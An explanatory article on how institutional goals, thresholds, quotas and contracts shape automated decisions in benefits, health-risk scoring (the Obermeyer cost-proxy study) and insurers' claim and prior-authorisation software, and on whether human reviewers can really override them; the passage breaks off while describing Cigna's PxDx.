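# How organisational incentives shape automated decisions and the authority of human reviewers

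## How an automated decision is made and what a reviewer can change

An automated decision system is software that uses data to make or recommend decisions about people. It applies either a fixed rule ("refuse if declared income exceeds the limit") or a statistical model that developers have fitted to past cases. Banks use such systems to grant loans, health insurers to approve treatment, and welfare agencies to set benefits and look for overpayments. Institutions usually say that a person also reviews the result. This reviewer, an employee or contractor who examines or signs the decision, is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. How well a reviewer can do this depends partly on the software and partly on the employer, which decides how long a review may take and what happens to staff who disagree with the result.

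### One claim, from data to appeal

The claimant in this example, Ruth Keller, is invented, as are the agency and the numbers. She is 58, worked in a warehouse until she injured her back, and has applied for a disability benefit. The agency collects her form, her wage records and her doctor's diagnosis codes.

The agency wants to know whether the claimant is entitled to the money. No database holds that fact, so the agency's developers chose a measurable outcome to predict instead (the target variable), which was whether an auditor later recorded the claim as an overpayment. They then ran a learning program on several years of old claims to find which patterns in the data went with a recorded overpayment. The resulting model takes in a new claim and returns a score, here the estimated probability of a recorded overpayment. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022)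 describes the same sequence for a bank loan, where a model estimates from transaction records how likely the applicant is to repay, and the bank lends or refuses in line with its business objectives.

Keller's score is 0.62. Its effect depends on the threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, which this agency has set at 0.5. The system pays claims below 0.5 automatically and passes the rest to a reviewer with a recommendation to refuse. In Keller's file, the reviewer finds a letter from her former employer explaining that the wages recorded for the months after her injury were back pay. The model did not use the letter because it came in as a scan. If the reviewer pays the claim and the payment goes through, this is an override, meaning a decision that departs from the system's output and takes effect. If the reviewer agrees with the recommendation, the agency sends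 Keller a notice of refusal and a deadline for appeal.

An appeal puts the claim before another official or a tribunal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body reverses. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 20 people appeal and 15 of them win. The overturn rate is 75%, but this doesn't mean that 750 of the refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal. More than 15 refusals may still have been wrong, because some people with good cases may give up without appealing.

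### Where the institution's goals enter

The agency's own goals can reach Keller's claim at four places, and only two of them are in the software.

One choice developers make is the target variable, which is what the model learns to predict. If the target is overpayments found in past audits, and auditors mostly checked warehouse workers, the model will give warehouse workers higher scores even if they were overpaid no more often than anyone else. Developers rarely choose such a stand-in out of malice. Caetano and colleagues point out that the quantity of real interest is often hard to measure, and give the example of a health programme whose designers used the cost of past care in place of illness.

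The threshold is another, because it contains a judgement about which mistake is worse. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write that judgement as a formula. Applied to the agency, let *c₁* be the loss from refusing someone who was entitled and *c₂* the loss from paying someone who was not. If *p* is the probability that the claim is bad, paying has an expected loss of *p* × *c₂* and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c₁*. The two are equal at

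*p\** = *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂*)

and below that point paying is the better bet. A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, provided that the score is a fair estimate of the probability. If the agency counted a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold would rise to two thirds, and Keller, at 0.62, would have her money without anyone opening her file.

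Staff targets and time limits also affect what a reviewer can change. A supervisor who expects 30 claims in an eight-hour day allows 16 minutes for each. That may be enough time to confirm a refusal, but not to read a scanned letter and justify departing from the recommendation.

Incentives also enter through the operator's pay. If a contractor runs the system and keeps a share of every payment stopped, the contractor earns as much from a mistaken refusal as from a correct one, at least until an appeal succeeds.

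Managers can give human staff a loose instruction and trust them to fill in the rest, but software needs an exact objective. Caetano and colleagues warn that managers may not be used to supplying one. They also describe how a manager whose bonus depends on profit may order a narrow objective despite knowing the harm it could do. Unlike the objective, quotas and fees do not appear in the code, so an auditor who examined only the agency's model would miss them.

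### Formal and real authority

Keller's reviewer has the right to pay the claim, but she may not control the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can each spend effort on finding out what a set of possible projects is worth. The subordinate then recommends one. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. A superior who has not learned them accepts the recommendation, because some of the projects are bad and a blind choice could be worse. The subordinate then in effect makes the decision, despite having no formal right to. Rubber-stamping is sensible for a superior who does not know the facts, so she need not be lazy or timid to do it. Overload makes it more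 likely, since a superior with many subordinates has little time to learn about each one's work. Urgency also makes it more likely. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives.

The 1997 paper is about people in firms. Its model can be extended, imperfectly, by treating the reviewer as the superior and the software as the subordinate. The superior in the model chooses how much to find out, whereas an employer can set how much time a reviewer has and limit what she sees. An agency can therefore shift real authority to its software while the reviewer still signs the decision.

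Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to this kind of arrangement. An organisation must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI identifies the organisation's preferred option with probability *E*. The employee learns what the options are worth with probability *e*, which rises with her effort. When the AI has the final say, her effort matters only if the AI has found nothing. When she has the final say, effort also lets her choose her own favourite over the AI's, so she has more reason to make an effort. In the simplest version of the model, her effort is 1 − *E* under the AI's authority and 1 − *βE* under her own, where *β* measures how far the organisation's preferred option also suits her. With *E* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, these values are 0.2 and 0.6. If *E* rises to 0.95, they fall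 to 0.05 and about 0.53. A better AI therefore reduces the employee's checking in both arrangements, and she does hardly any when the AI has the final say.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than it could have had, because the flaws keep its staff alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a related finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer.

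Athey and colleagues offer a theoretical model without data, and it counts the gains of the organisation and its employee but not the claimant's. In the model, the case for giving authority to the AI is stronger when the employee's preferences are far from the organisation's. That would include a reviewer who cared more about entitled claimants than about a savings target. A division of authority that is efficient in this model is therefore efficient for the agency, and it benefits Keller only as far as the agency's goals include her interests.

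What would Keller's reviewer need in order to have real authority? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over it or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. In a claims office this comes down to five practical requirements:

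- Power to change the result. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Relevant information. The reviewer has to see the employer's letter, and she has to know that 0.62 is the probability of an audit finding and not of fraud.
- Time to use that information.
- Competence, both in benefit rules and in the ways the system fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases in which the output is known to be wrong.
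- No penalty for disagreeing. The same book asks that an override carry no career cost where managers count cases completed. Small penalties matter as well: Sterz and colleagues suggest that staff who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they have no ready explanation.

Better screens and training can provide some of this, but they do less to change reviewers' motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

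Real authority does not guarantee good decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, observes that officials in most high-stakes settings are already allowed to override algorithms, and argues from the research that their overrides tend to make decisions worse. Whether a reviewer could have changed a result is therefore a separate question from whether she would have improved it.

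### Two reasons for agreeing with the machine

Suppose the reviewer refuses Keller's claim. She may have assumed the recommendation was right and left the letter unopened. That is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere.

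Or she may have read the letter, concluded that Keller was probably entitled, and refused anyway, because a payment that went wrong after a warning from the system would count against her. Here her incentives favour deference. McLaughlin and Spiess model this by adding a penalty, *Δ*, for paying a bad claim against the recommendation. The reviewer's personal cut-off falls from *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂*) to *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂* + *Δ*). Suppose that, after weighing the letter with the recommendation, she lowers her estimate of the probability that the claim is bad to 0.35. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, her cut-off is 0.5 and she pays. If *Δ* is 2, her cut-off is 0.25 and she refuses. Her estimate is the same in both cases, so a course on the dangers of trusting computers would not change her decision.

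*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides field evidence of something like this in Kentucky bail decisions. Algorithms were already in use there when the state introduced explicit recommendations, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this pattern consistent with judges facing less liability for a mistake when they have followed the recommendation. The effect favoured defendants, so the protection a recommendation gives the decision-maker can help the person concerned as well as hurt them.

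To counter automation bias, Sterz and colleagues discuss having reviewers practise on erroneous outputs and showing them the output only after they have formed their own view. Where reviewers are rewarded for deferring, the consequences of disagreeing need to change, for instance by auditing agreements as often as overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain, so that the reviewer has nothing to depart from. Incentives can also affect how much people rely on advice more generally. In an experiment with 180 participants, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a redesigned incentive significantly reduced over-reliance on AI, though the paper warns that a badly designed one can distort behaviour.

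The two can be hard to separate in practice. A reviewer with 16 minutes per claim has a reason to skip the letter, and after a year of skipping letters she may no longer notice that she does it. Someone who saw an agreement rate of 98% could not tell which of the two caused it, or whether the system was right 98% of the time.

### Why institutions automate

That last possibility deserves weight because officials deciding without the system also make mistakes. Without a score, Keller's result might depend on which official opened her file. Caetano and colleagues cite ample evidence of bias in human decisions and of noise (similar cases getting different answers for no good reason). They add that an organisation that does not measure its staff's decisions may have no idea how good those decisions are. Green, a critic of relying on human oversight, accepts that there is evidence that algorithms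 make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges in one bail setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, also reports a small study in which some judges did better.

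Speed and cost are also legitimate reasons to automate. A system that pays straightforward claims on the day they arrive spares people weeks without money they are entitled to, and it frees staff for the difficult files. However, an automated system also repeats its mistakes consistently. A careless official can harm only the people whose files she handles, but a single software error can, as Caetano and colleagues note, reach an organisation's entire customer base at once.

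Keller's refusal could have come from a poorly chosen target variable, a threshold set to avoid wrongful payments more than wrongful refusals, a daily quota, or a contractor's fee, and her notice might have the same wording in every case. Telling these causes apart in a real system requires asking what the institution's goal was, where it entered the decision, and what the reviewer could change.

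## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

In the Keller example, the agency could not look up whether a claim was valid, so it predicted something it could look up. American hospitals and insurers did much the same when they chose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used commercial score, the data behind it and the patients' medical records. They found that the score ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, and that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

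The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, gives a figure of 70 million for this product alone.

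### Why spending was a convenient target

Ideally, health systems would pick the patients a programme can help most. That requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without it, which is hard. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict needs instead.

Needs are hard to measure too, because no single number captures illness. Spending is much easier to measure, because insurers already hold priced claims for the treatment they cover, and dollars can be added up across diseases. Sicker people also cost more to treat on average, so spending looks like a fair stand-in for illness.

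Payers had their own reasons to favour cost as the target. The patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, under which a health system gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs, so it wants to know next year's spending anyway. The industry also judged its products by how well they predicted cost, which is how the Society of Actuaries measured accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms. A developer who chose to predict illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison. Profit can't be the whole explanation, though, since non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

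A goal can thus enter a score through the choice of target, even if nobody instructs the software to favour patients who cost less or more. The result is a proxy error, which is a gap between the target and the thing it stands for. This error can be large even when the model predicts its target very well.

### Equal illness, unequal scores

Two hypothetical patients, Adams and Brooks, each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and arthritis. Adams has paid sick leave and lives near a clinic. He sees his specialists on schedule, and his care costs $10,000 a year, or $2,500 per condition. Brooks works shifts and lives two bus rides from the same clinic. He misses appointments and puts off an operation, and his care costs $8,000 a year, or $2,000 per condition.

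Suppose a model fitted to past claims predicts the same costs for next year. If the programme's cut-off is $9,000, Adams gets a nurse and Brooks doesn't. Both predictions come true, so checking them against the bills would reveal no error. If the developers had trained the model to predict the number of active conditions instead, and it had done so equally well, both men would have scored 4.

Brooks would need a fifth condition to reach Adams's score, since 5 × $2,000 = $10,000. Among patients with the same score, those who have more trouble getting care will therefore tend to be sicker.

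This arithmetic doesn't use race, and the developer of the real score had excluded race from its inputs. Race still affected the score through access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other obstacles that go with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which patients with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

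### What the researchers measured

The study covered all primary care patients in risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, over about 100,000 patient-years. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare. The researchers matched each patient's score, which the software calculated from the previous year's claims, with the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from the following year.

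The hospital used two thresholds, which are also a management choice. The system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, with background data and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

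The cost predictions, by contrast, were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. An auditor who tested only whether the model predicted costs equally well for both groups would have passed the model.

To estimate how many places the gap in health affected, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but a hospital could not expect a better model to match it, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. When the researchers trained a model to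 predict active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%.

### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could in principle have repaired some of the damage. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, less than half the number above the automatic threshold, so even a very high score did not guarantee a place. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients with four simulated groups of the same size:

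| How the patients were chosen | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Ranking patients by predicted cost alone would have produced a group that was 17.2% Black, compared with 29.2% if they had been ranked by predicted illness. The group actually enrolled was 19.2% Black, which closed about a sixth of that gap. The doctors' judgement may have contributed less than this suggests. Choosing patients at random, with the same enrolment rate at each level of the score, would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and the difference between that and the actual figure was not statistically significant.

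The enrolled patients also had no more illness than the random draw, accounting for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions against 3.4%. Choosing sicker patients with the same scores would have nearly doubled the amount of illness the programme reached and raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black to 26.9%.

The study doesn't test why the doctors corrected so little, and some of the reasons may have been outside their control. Enrolment also depended on administrative conditions that the simulations leave out, such as where a patient's practice was and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Doctors received no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile. They may also have chosen patients who seemed likely to take part or to benefit, who were not necessarily the sickest.

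Lack of information is another plausible reason. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little treatment in the past. A doctor who sees patients one at a time would also have had trouble discovering this alone, because a difference of one chronic condition between groups with the same score becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of records. The doctors had formal authority over referrals, but they had little reason to distrust the score if they didn't know what it predicted. The study has no data on their workload or on what the hospital rewarded, so it can't separate automation bias from incentives to defer.

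### Whether cost was a legitimate target

The paper did not name the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that the product's cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

That is true, and the study's figures support it. Future cost is the right thing for an insurer to predict when setting a budget. Obermeyer and colleagues also accept that care management programmes aim partly to reduce costs, and that the patients with the highest future costs could benefit most.

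The hospital used the score to allocate care. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that a programme could manage them. For that purpose, a patient's bills matter only as evidence of illness, and they were less reliable evidence for Black patients.

Suppose that saving money had been the only purpose. Total cost would still have been a doubtful target, because care management doesn't reduce every kind of spending. It works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A payer who wanted savings would do better to look for avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their target, and examined the top 3% of patients under each:

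| Target variable | Black share of top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% |

The model trained on avoidable cost selected patients with more avoidable spending than the model trained on total cost did, and about 50% more of them were Black. The patients selected by the model trained on illness had nearly as much avoidable spending as those selected by the total-cost model. A hospital trying to prevent expensive crises could therefore have predicted illness instead with very little loss. Predicting total cost is defensible only if the programme's purpose was to find the patients with the largest total bills, whether or not anyone could reduce them.

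The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect proxy, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones a nurse can help most. Choosing between the targets means deciding what the programme is for, and a data scientist can't settle that by comparing how accurately each can be predicted.

The company also pointed to the people using its product, saying in a statement carried by Government Technology that the software identified gaps in care that health systems and doctors could then address. Optum told customers that such tools should never replace a doctor's expertise, Morse reported in Healthcare Finance News. The enrolment figures show that this safeguard made little difference at one hospital.

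### What has happened since

Obermeyer and colleagues report that after they contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the same data and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build improved targets into a future version, and the researchers took no pay for this work. The result suggests that proxy error can be reduced with little effort once someone has found it, although the test used past data and doesn't show whom hospitals enrolled afterwards.

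Regulators also responded quickly. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. Eight of the largest US health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Milliman used Medicare data to examine its own commercial risk model for the same kind of bias (Milliman, 2020).

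Researchers have since made it routine to check a model's choice of target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) lists this choice among the first sources of bias to examine, and includes a check on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The wider evidence is still limited. A federal review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, searched 11,500 citations and found 58 studies that met its criteria.

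US law now addresses these tools directly, but regulators weakened some of the protections in 2026. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 (Federal Register, 2024) that includes a section on "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including a paper flowchart. Organisations that use such tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The score in this study did not use race as an input, so a hospital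 that checked only tools that do would have missed it.

A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025 but left the section on decision tools in place. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the provisions the court did not strike down remain in force.

Another change may matter more for scores like this one. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new final rule under Title VI, the civil rights law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact to establish discrimination under that law. Disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it, and the cost-based score caused harm of this kind. The section on decision tools is part of a separate law, but if HHS reads the two laws alike, that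 section may become harder to enforce against unintended racial effects.

Doctors may also get less information about what a score predicts. Federal certification rules had required developers of electronic health record software to support "source attributes" (background details about a decision tool) and to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the certification office removed both requirements in a rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026, partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information.

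## Insurance software whose settings control refusals

The hospital's risk score picked the wrong patients because of what its developers had chosen to predict. An insurer can change who receives money without changing the prediction or its written coverage rules. Managers can lower the dollar value that software gives to an injury, send more requests to reviewers who will refuse some of them, or make refusals so cheap that issuing them in bulk saves money. Former employees and company documents describe these practices in three systems: Colossus, EviCore's "dial" and Cigna's PxDx.

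### Colossus and the price of an injury

Colossus estimates what an insurer should pay someone hurt in a car accident. Claims adjusters used to value pain and suffering from experience because, unlike medical bills and lost wages, it has no paperwork. With Colossus, the adjuster answers questions about the injury, its treatment and the outlook for recovery. About 10,000 rules turn the answers into severity points, and a curve converts the points into a range of dollar values.

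Insurers call adjusting this curve "tuning". Allstate, a large US car insurer, had 119 tuning regions and compared each with recent settlements every 12 to 18 months, according to the regulatory agreement attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). If people with similar injuries had settled for more, the recommended values should rise.

An insurer can also tune the program to a savings target. *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Romano and Hunter, 2012), quotes a 1996 tuning manual that lists "desired projected savings" among the grounds for a tuning decision. Suppose an insurer has been paying $10,000 for a certain neck injury. If it tunes the program so that past payments come to 1.25 times the recommended maximum, the new maximum is $10,000 / 1.25 = $8,000. Every adjuster in the region now sees a figure 20% lower, although nobody has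 changed the policy or the rules for scoring injuries. An Allstate memo from court records describes a reduction of about this size. If adjusters then settle at $8,000, the next tuning will use those settlements to value the injury, so the cut can sustain itself.

Romano had been Allstate's in-house expert on Colossus, but he was writing for a group that wanted tighter regulation. Millions of pages from the same lawsuit remain confidential.

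Insurers differed in how they treated adjusters who wanted to pay more than the program's range allowed. Romano and Hunter reproduce one insurer's notes about its competitors. According to the notes, some used a "hammer" approach, which required adjusters to stay within the range. At Ohio Casualty, only a manager could waive Colossus. Another company let adjusters exceed the maximum if a supervisor agreed, and a third left the decision to the adjuster but could run reports on who had complied.

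Some adjusters changed the answers they entered into Colossus instead of asking for an exception. ISO, a rival vendor, told potential clients that the software's savings fell from about 20% to between 1% and 7% as adjusters learned which answers produced the amount they needed. ISO had a reason to exaggerate this decline, because it was selling a product that logged repeated attempts and could alert a supervisor. If ISO was right, adjusters were paying more, and a count of formal overrides would not have included these payments.

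In 2010, after an 18-month examination, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The money went to regulators, not claimants, mainly to train examiners in claims software. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. The regulators found no institutional underpayment and no evidence of improper tuning, though Automotive Fleet's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Settlement Over Claims Handling* reports that they found the company had not tuned the program consistently across regions. They analysed data on nearly two million claims but did not open individual claim files, so they could not say whether Allstate had underpaid any particular person.

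They also found that Allstate settled over 90% of Colossus claims within its "Evaluation Range". A senior employee sets that range after reviewing the whole file, so the finding doesn't show that adjusters obeyed the software. The regulators wanted Colossus to be a guide and not a "controlling factor", as the claims-industry publication CLM put it. Allstate therefore promised not to reward adjusters, or the senior employees who set the range, for settling above or below the program's value. Romano and Hunter object that the promise did not cover bonuses for those employees' superiors. The promise also protects only an adjuster's freedom to depart from the recommended value. If head office cuts that value by 20% and an adjuster then adds 10%, the payment is still 12% lower than it would have been without the cut.

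### EviCore's dial

EviCore reviews requests for prior authorisation of scans, heart procedures, cancer treatment and other expensive care. A doctor must get this approval from the insurer before a treatment, or the insurer will not pay for it. Cigna owns EviCore, but more than 100 insurers use it, and its decisions affect about 100 million people. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the company based on internal documents, corporate data and dozens of interviews. Almost all the interviewees stayed anonymous because they still worked in the industry.

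When a doctor's office enters a request, EviCore's algorithm estimates the chance of approval. If the estimate is high enough, the system approves the request at once. Otherwise it passes the request to nurses and doctors, who compare it with the company's medical guidelines. The algorithm cannot refuse a request, and only a doctor can issue a final refusal.

Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial" because EviCore could adjust its threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a request that scores 80% is approved without human review. Raising the threshold to 95% sends the same request to a reviewer, who may find a reason to refuse it. Five former employees said that EviCore could increase reviews this way, and that more reviews made refusals more likely.

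Management can therefore increase refusals by moving the threshold, even if every reviewer applies the same guidelines in the same way. EviCore said that its decisions rest solely on its guidelines, and that reviewers work separately from the staff who develop algorithms and deal with clients. Both statements could be true even if management increased refusals in this way.

A former sales executive said insurers asked about "controlling the spend" rather than explicitly asking for more refusals. Another former employee said Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly say whether it used such plans, and Cigna did not answer questions about them. Former employees said EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without telling clients when the savings looked too small to justify its contract. If doctors or employers complained about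 refusals, EviCore could move the threshold back down.

Some clients pay EviCore a flat rate. Under its more profitable "risk contracts", EviCore takes responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore keeps the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. EviCore told insurers to expect each dollar spent on its services to reduce spending on care and other costs by three dollars. Its salespeople also boasted of a 15% increase in denials. Medicare has since begun a trial called WISeR that also gives review companies a share of savings.

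### Where to set the threshold

A short calculation shows how these payments affect the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a review ends in approval, *S* the saving from a refusal and *c* the cost of a review. A review costs *c* every time and saves *S* with probability 1 − *p*, so it pays when

(1 − *p*)*S* > *c*

Automatic approval should therefore start at

*p* = 1 − *c*/*S*

Suppose a refusal saves $1,000 and a review costs $50 (these are not EviCore's figures). The threshold is then 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. A request with a 90% chance of approval still goes to a reviewer, because the $50 review saves the payer an expected $100.

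This calculation leaves out the time patients spend waiting. AcademyHealth (2026), in a guide for policymakers, asks whether prior authorisation saves more than it costs once delayed care is counted. If delay does $150 of harm to each patient whose request goes to review, the full cost of a review is $200 and the threshold falls to 0.80.

The two thresholds treat requests between 0.80 and 0.95 differently. If reviewers check 1,000 requests that each have a 90% chance of approval, the reviews cost the payer $50,000 and produce 100 refusals worth $100,000 to it, so it gains $50,000. The delay does $150,000 of harm, most of it to the 900 patients whose requests the reviewers approve. Counting everyone, the reviews produce a net loss of $100,000.

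The operator's contract matters as well. A company that bears the cost of reviews and keeps half the savings gains only $500 from each refusal:

| Whose gains and losses count | Saving per refusal | Cost per review | Automatic approval starts at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A payer that keeps all the savings | $1,000 | $50 | 0.95 |
| An operator that keeps half the savings | $500 | $50 | 0.90 |
| The payer and the patients who wait | $1,000 | $200 | 0.80 |

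An operator paid a flat fee keeps none of the savings from refusals, and extra reviews cost it money, so it has little reason to refuse more until the client asks what it is getting for the fee. Former EviCore employees describe this pressure, so a flat fee doesn't remove the incentive to refuse.

The formula also treats every refusal as a saving, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. Counting the harm from wrongful refusals would lower the threshold further. But some refusals spare patients useless or dangerous procedures, and insurers cite studies that found 20% to 45% of some treatments to be wasteful or ineffective.

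Reviews can also save money without refusals. After Vermont's Medicaid programme hired EviCore, doctors made fewer requests, and those for cardiology scans fell by 38% in a little over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect". Cigna said doctors had learned to stop ordering inappropriate services, while doctors said the process discouraged legitimate requests. Refusal rates can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out requests that doctors never made.

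The harm caused by delay is also difficult to measure. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for a 61-year-old man in Ohio, and later approved a cheaper stress test. He died of cardiac arrest the day after the test, about three months after the original refusal. Of the four cardiology experts ProPublica asked about the case, three thought the catheter examination was appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test.

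### Refusal rates and four-minute reviews

Arkansas requires companies to publish their refusal rates. ProPublica's analysis found that EviCore had refused almost 20% of requests there, in full or in part, since 2021. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 7% in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people in place of traditional Medicare. AcademyHealth gives 7.7% for 2024, but adds that the rate was much higher for some services. EviCore specialises in complex and expensive procedures, which any company might refuse more often, so the gap does not measure the effect of the software's settings.

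In the same year, appeals overturned 80.7% of the Medicare Advantage denials that patients or doctors challenged. The figure excludes denials that no one appealed.

Reviewers at EviCore had little time to catch mistakes. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who joined the company as a reviewer in 2018, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. She often reviewed requests from outside her specialty, and she left after nine months. EviCore responded that its clinical staff reported high satisfaction and that its most common reason for refusing a request was missing information.

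A reviewer working under Miller's quota was allowed to depart from a guideline but had little time to work out when she should, as with the 16-minute limit in the Keller example. Raising the threshold would send reviewers more files, so unless more were hired, they would have even less time for each one.

EviCore told ProPublica that it used algorithms only to speed up approval of appropriate care. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a company for reducing payments, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

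### PxDx and the cost of saying no

Cigna normally had a nurse and a doctor look at a claim before refusing it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that. If a test costs $350 and a review costs $300, for example, the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 300/350, or about 0.14. The insurer should then pay without a review unless it is at least 86% sure that the review would end in a refusal.

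Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, worked with his team to make refusals cheaper. According to an earlier investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, published in 2023, Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one. The company called it PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

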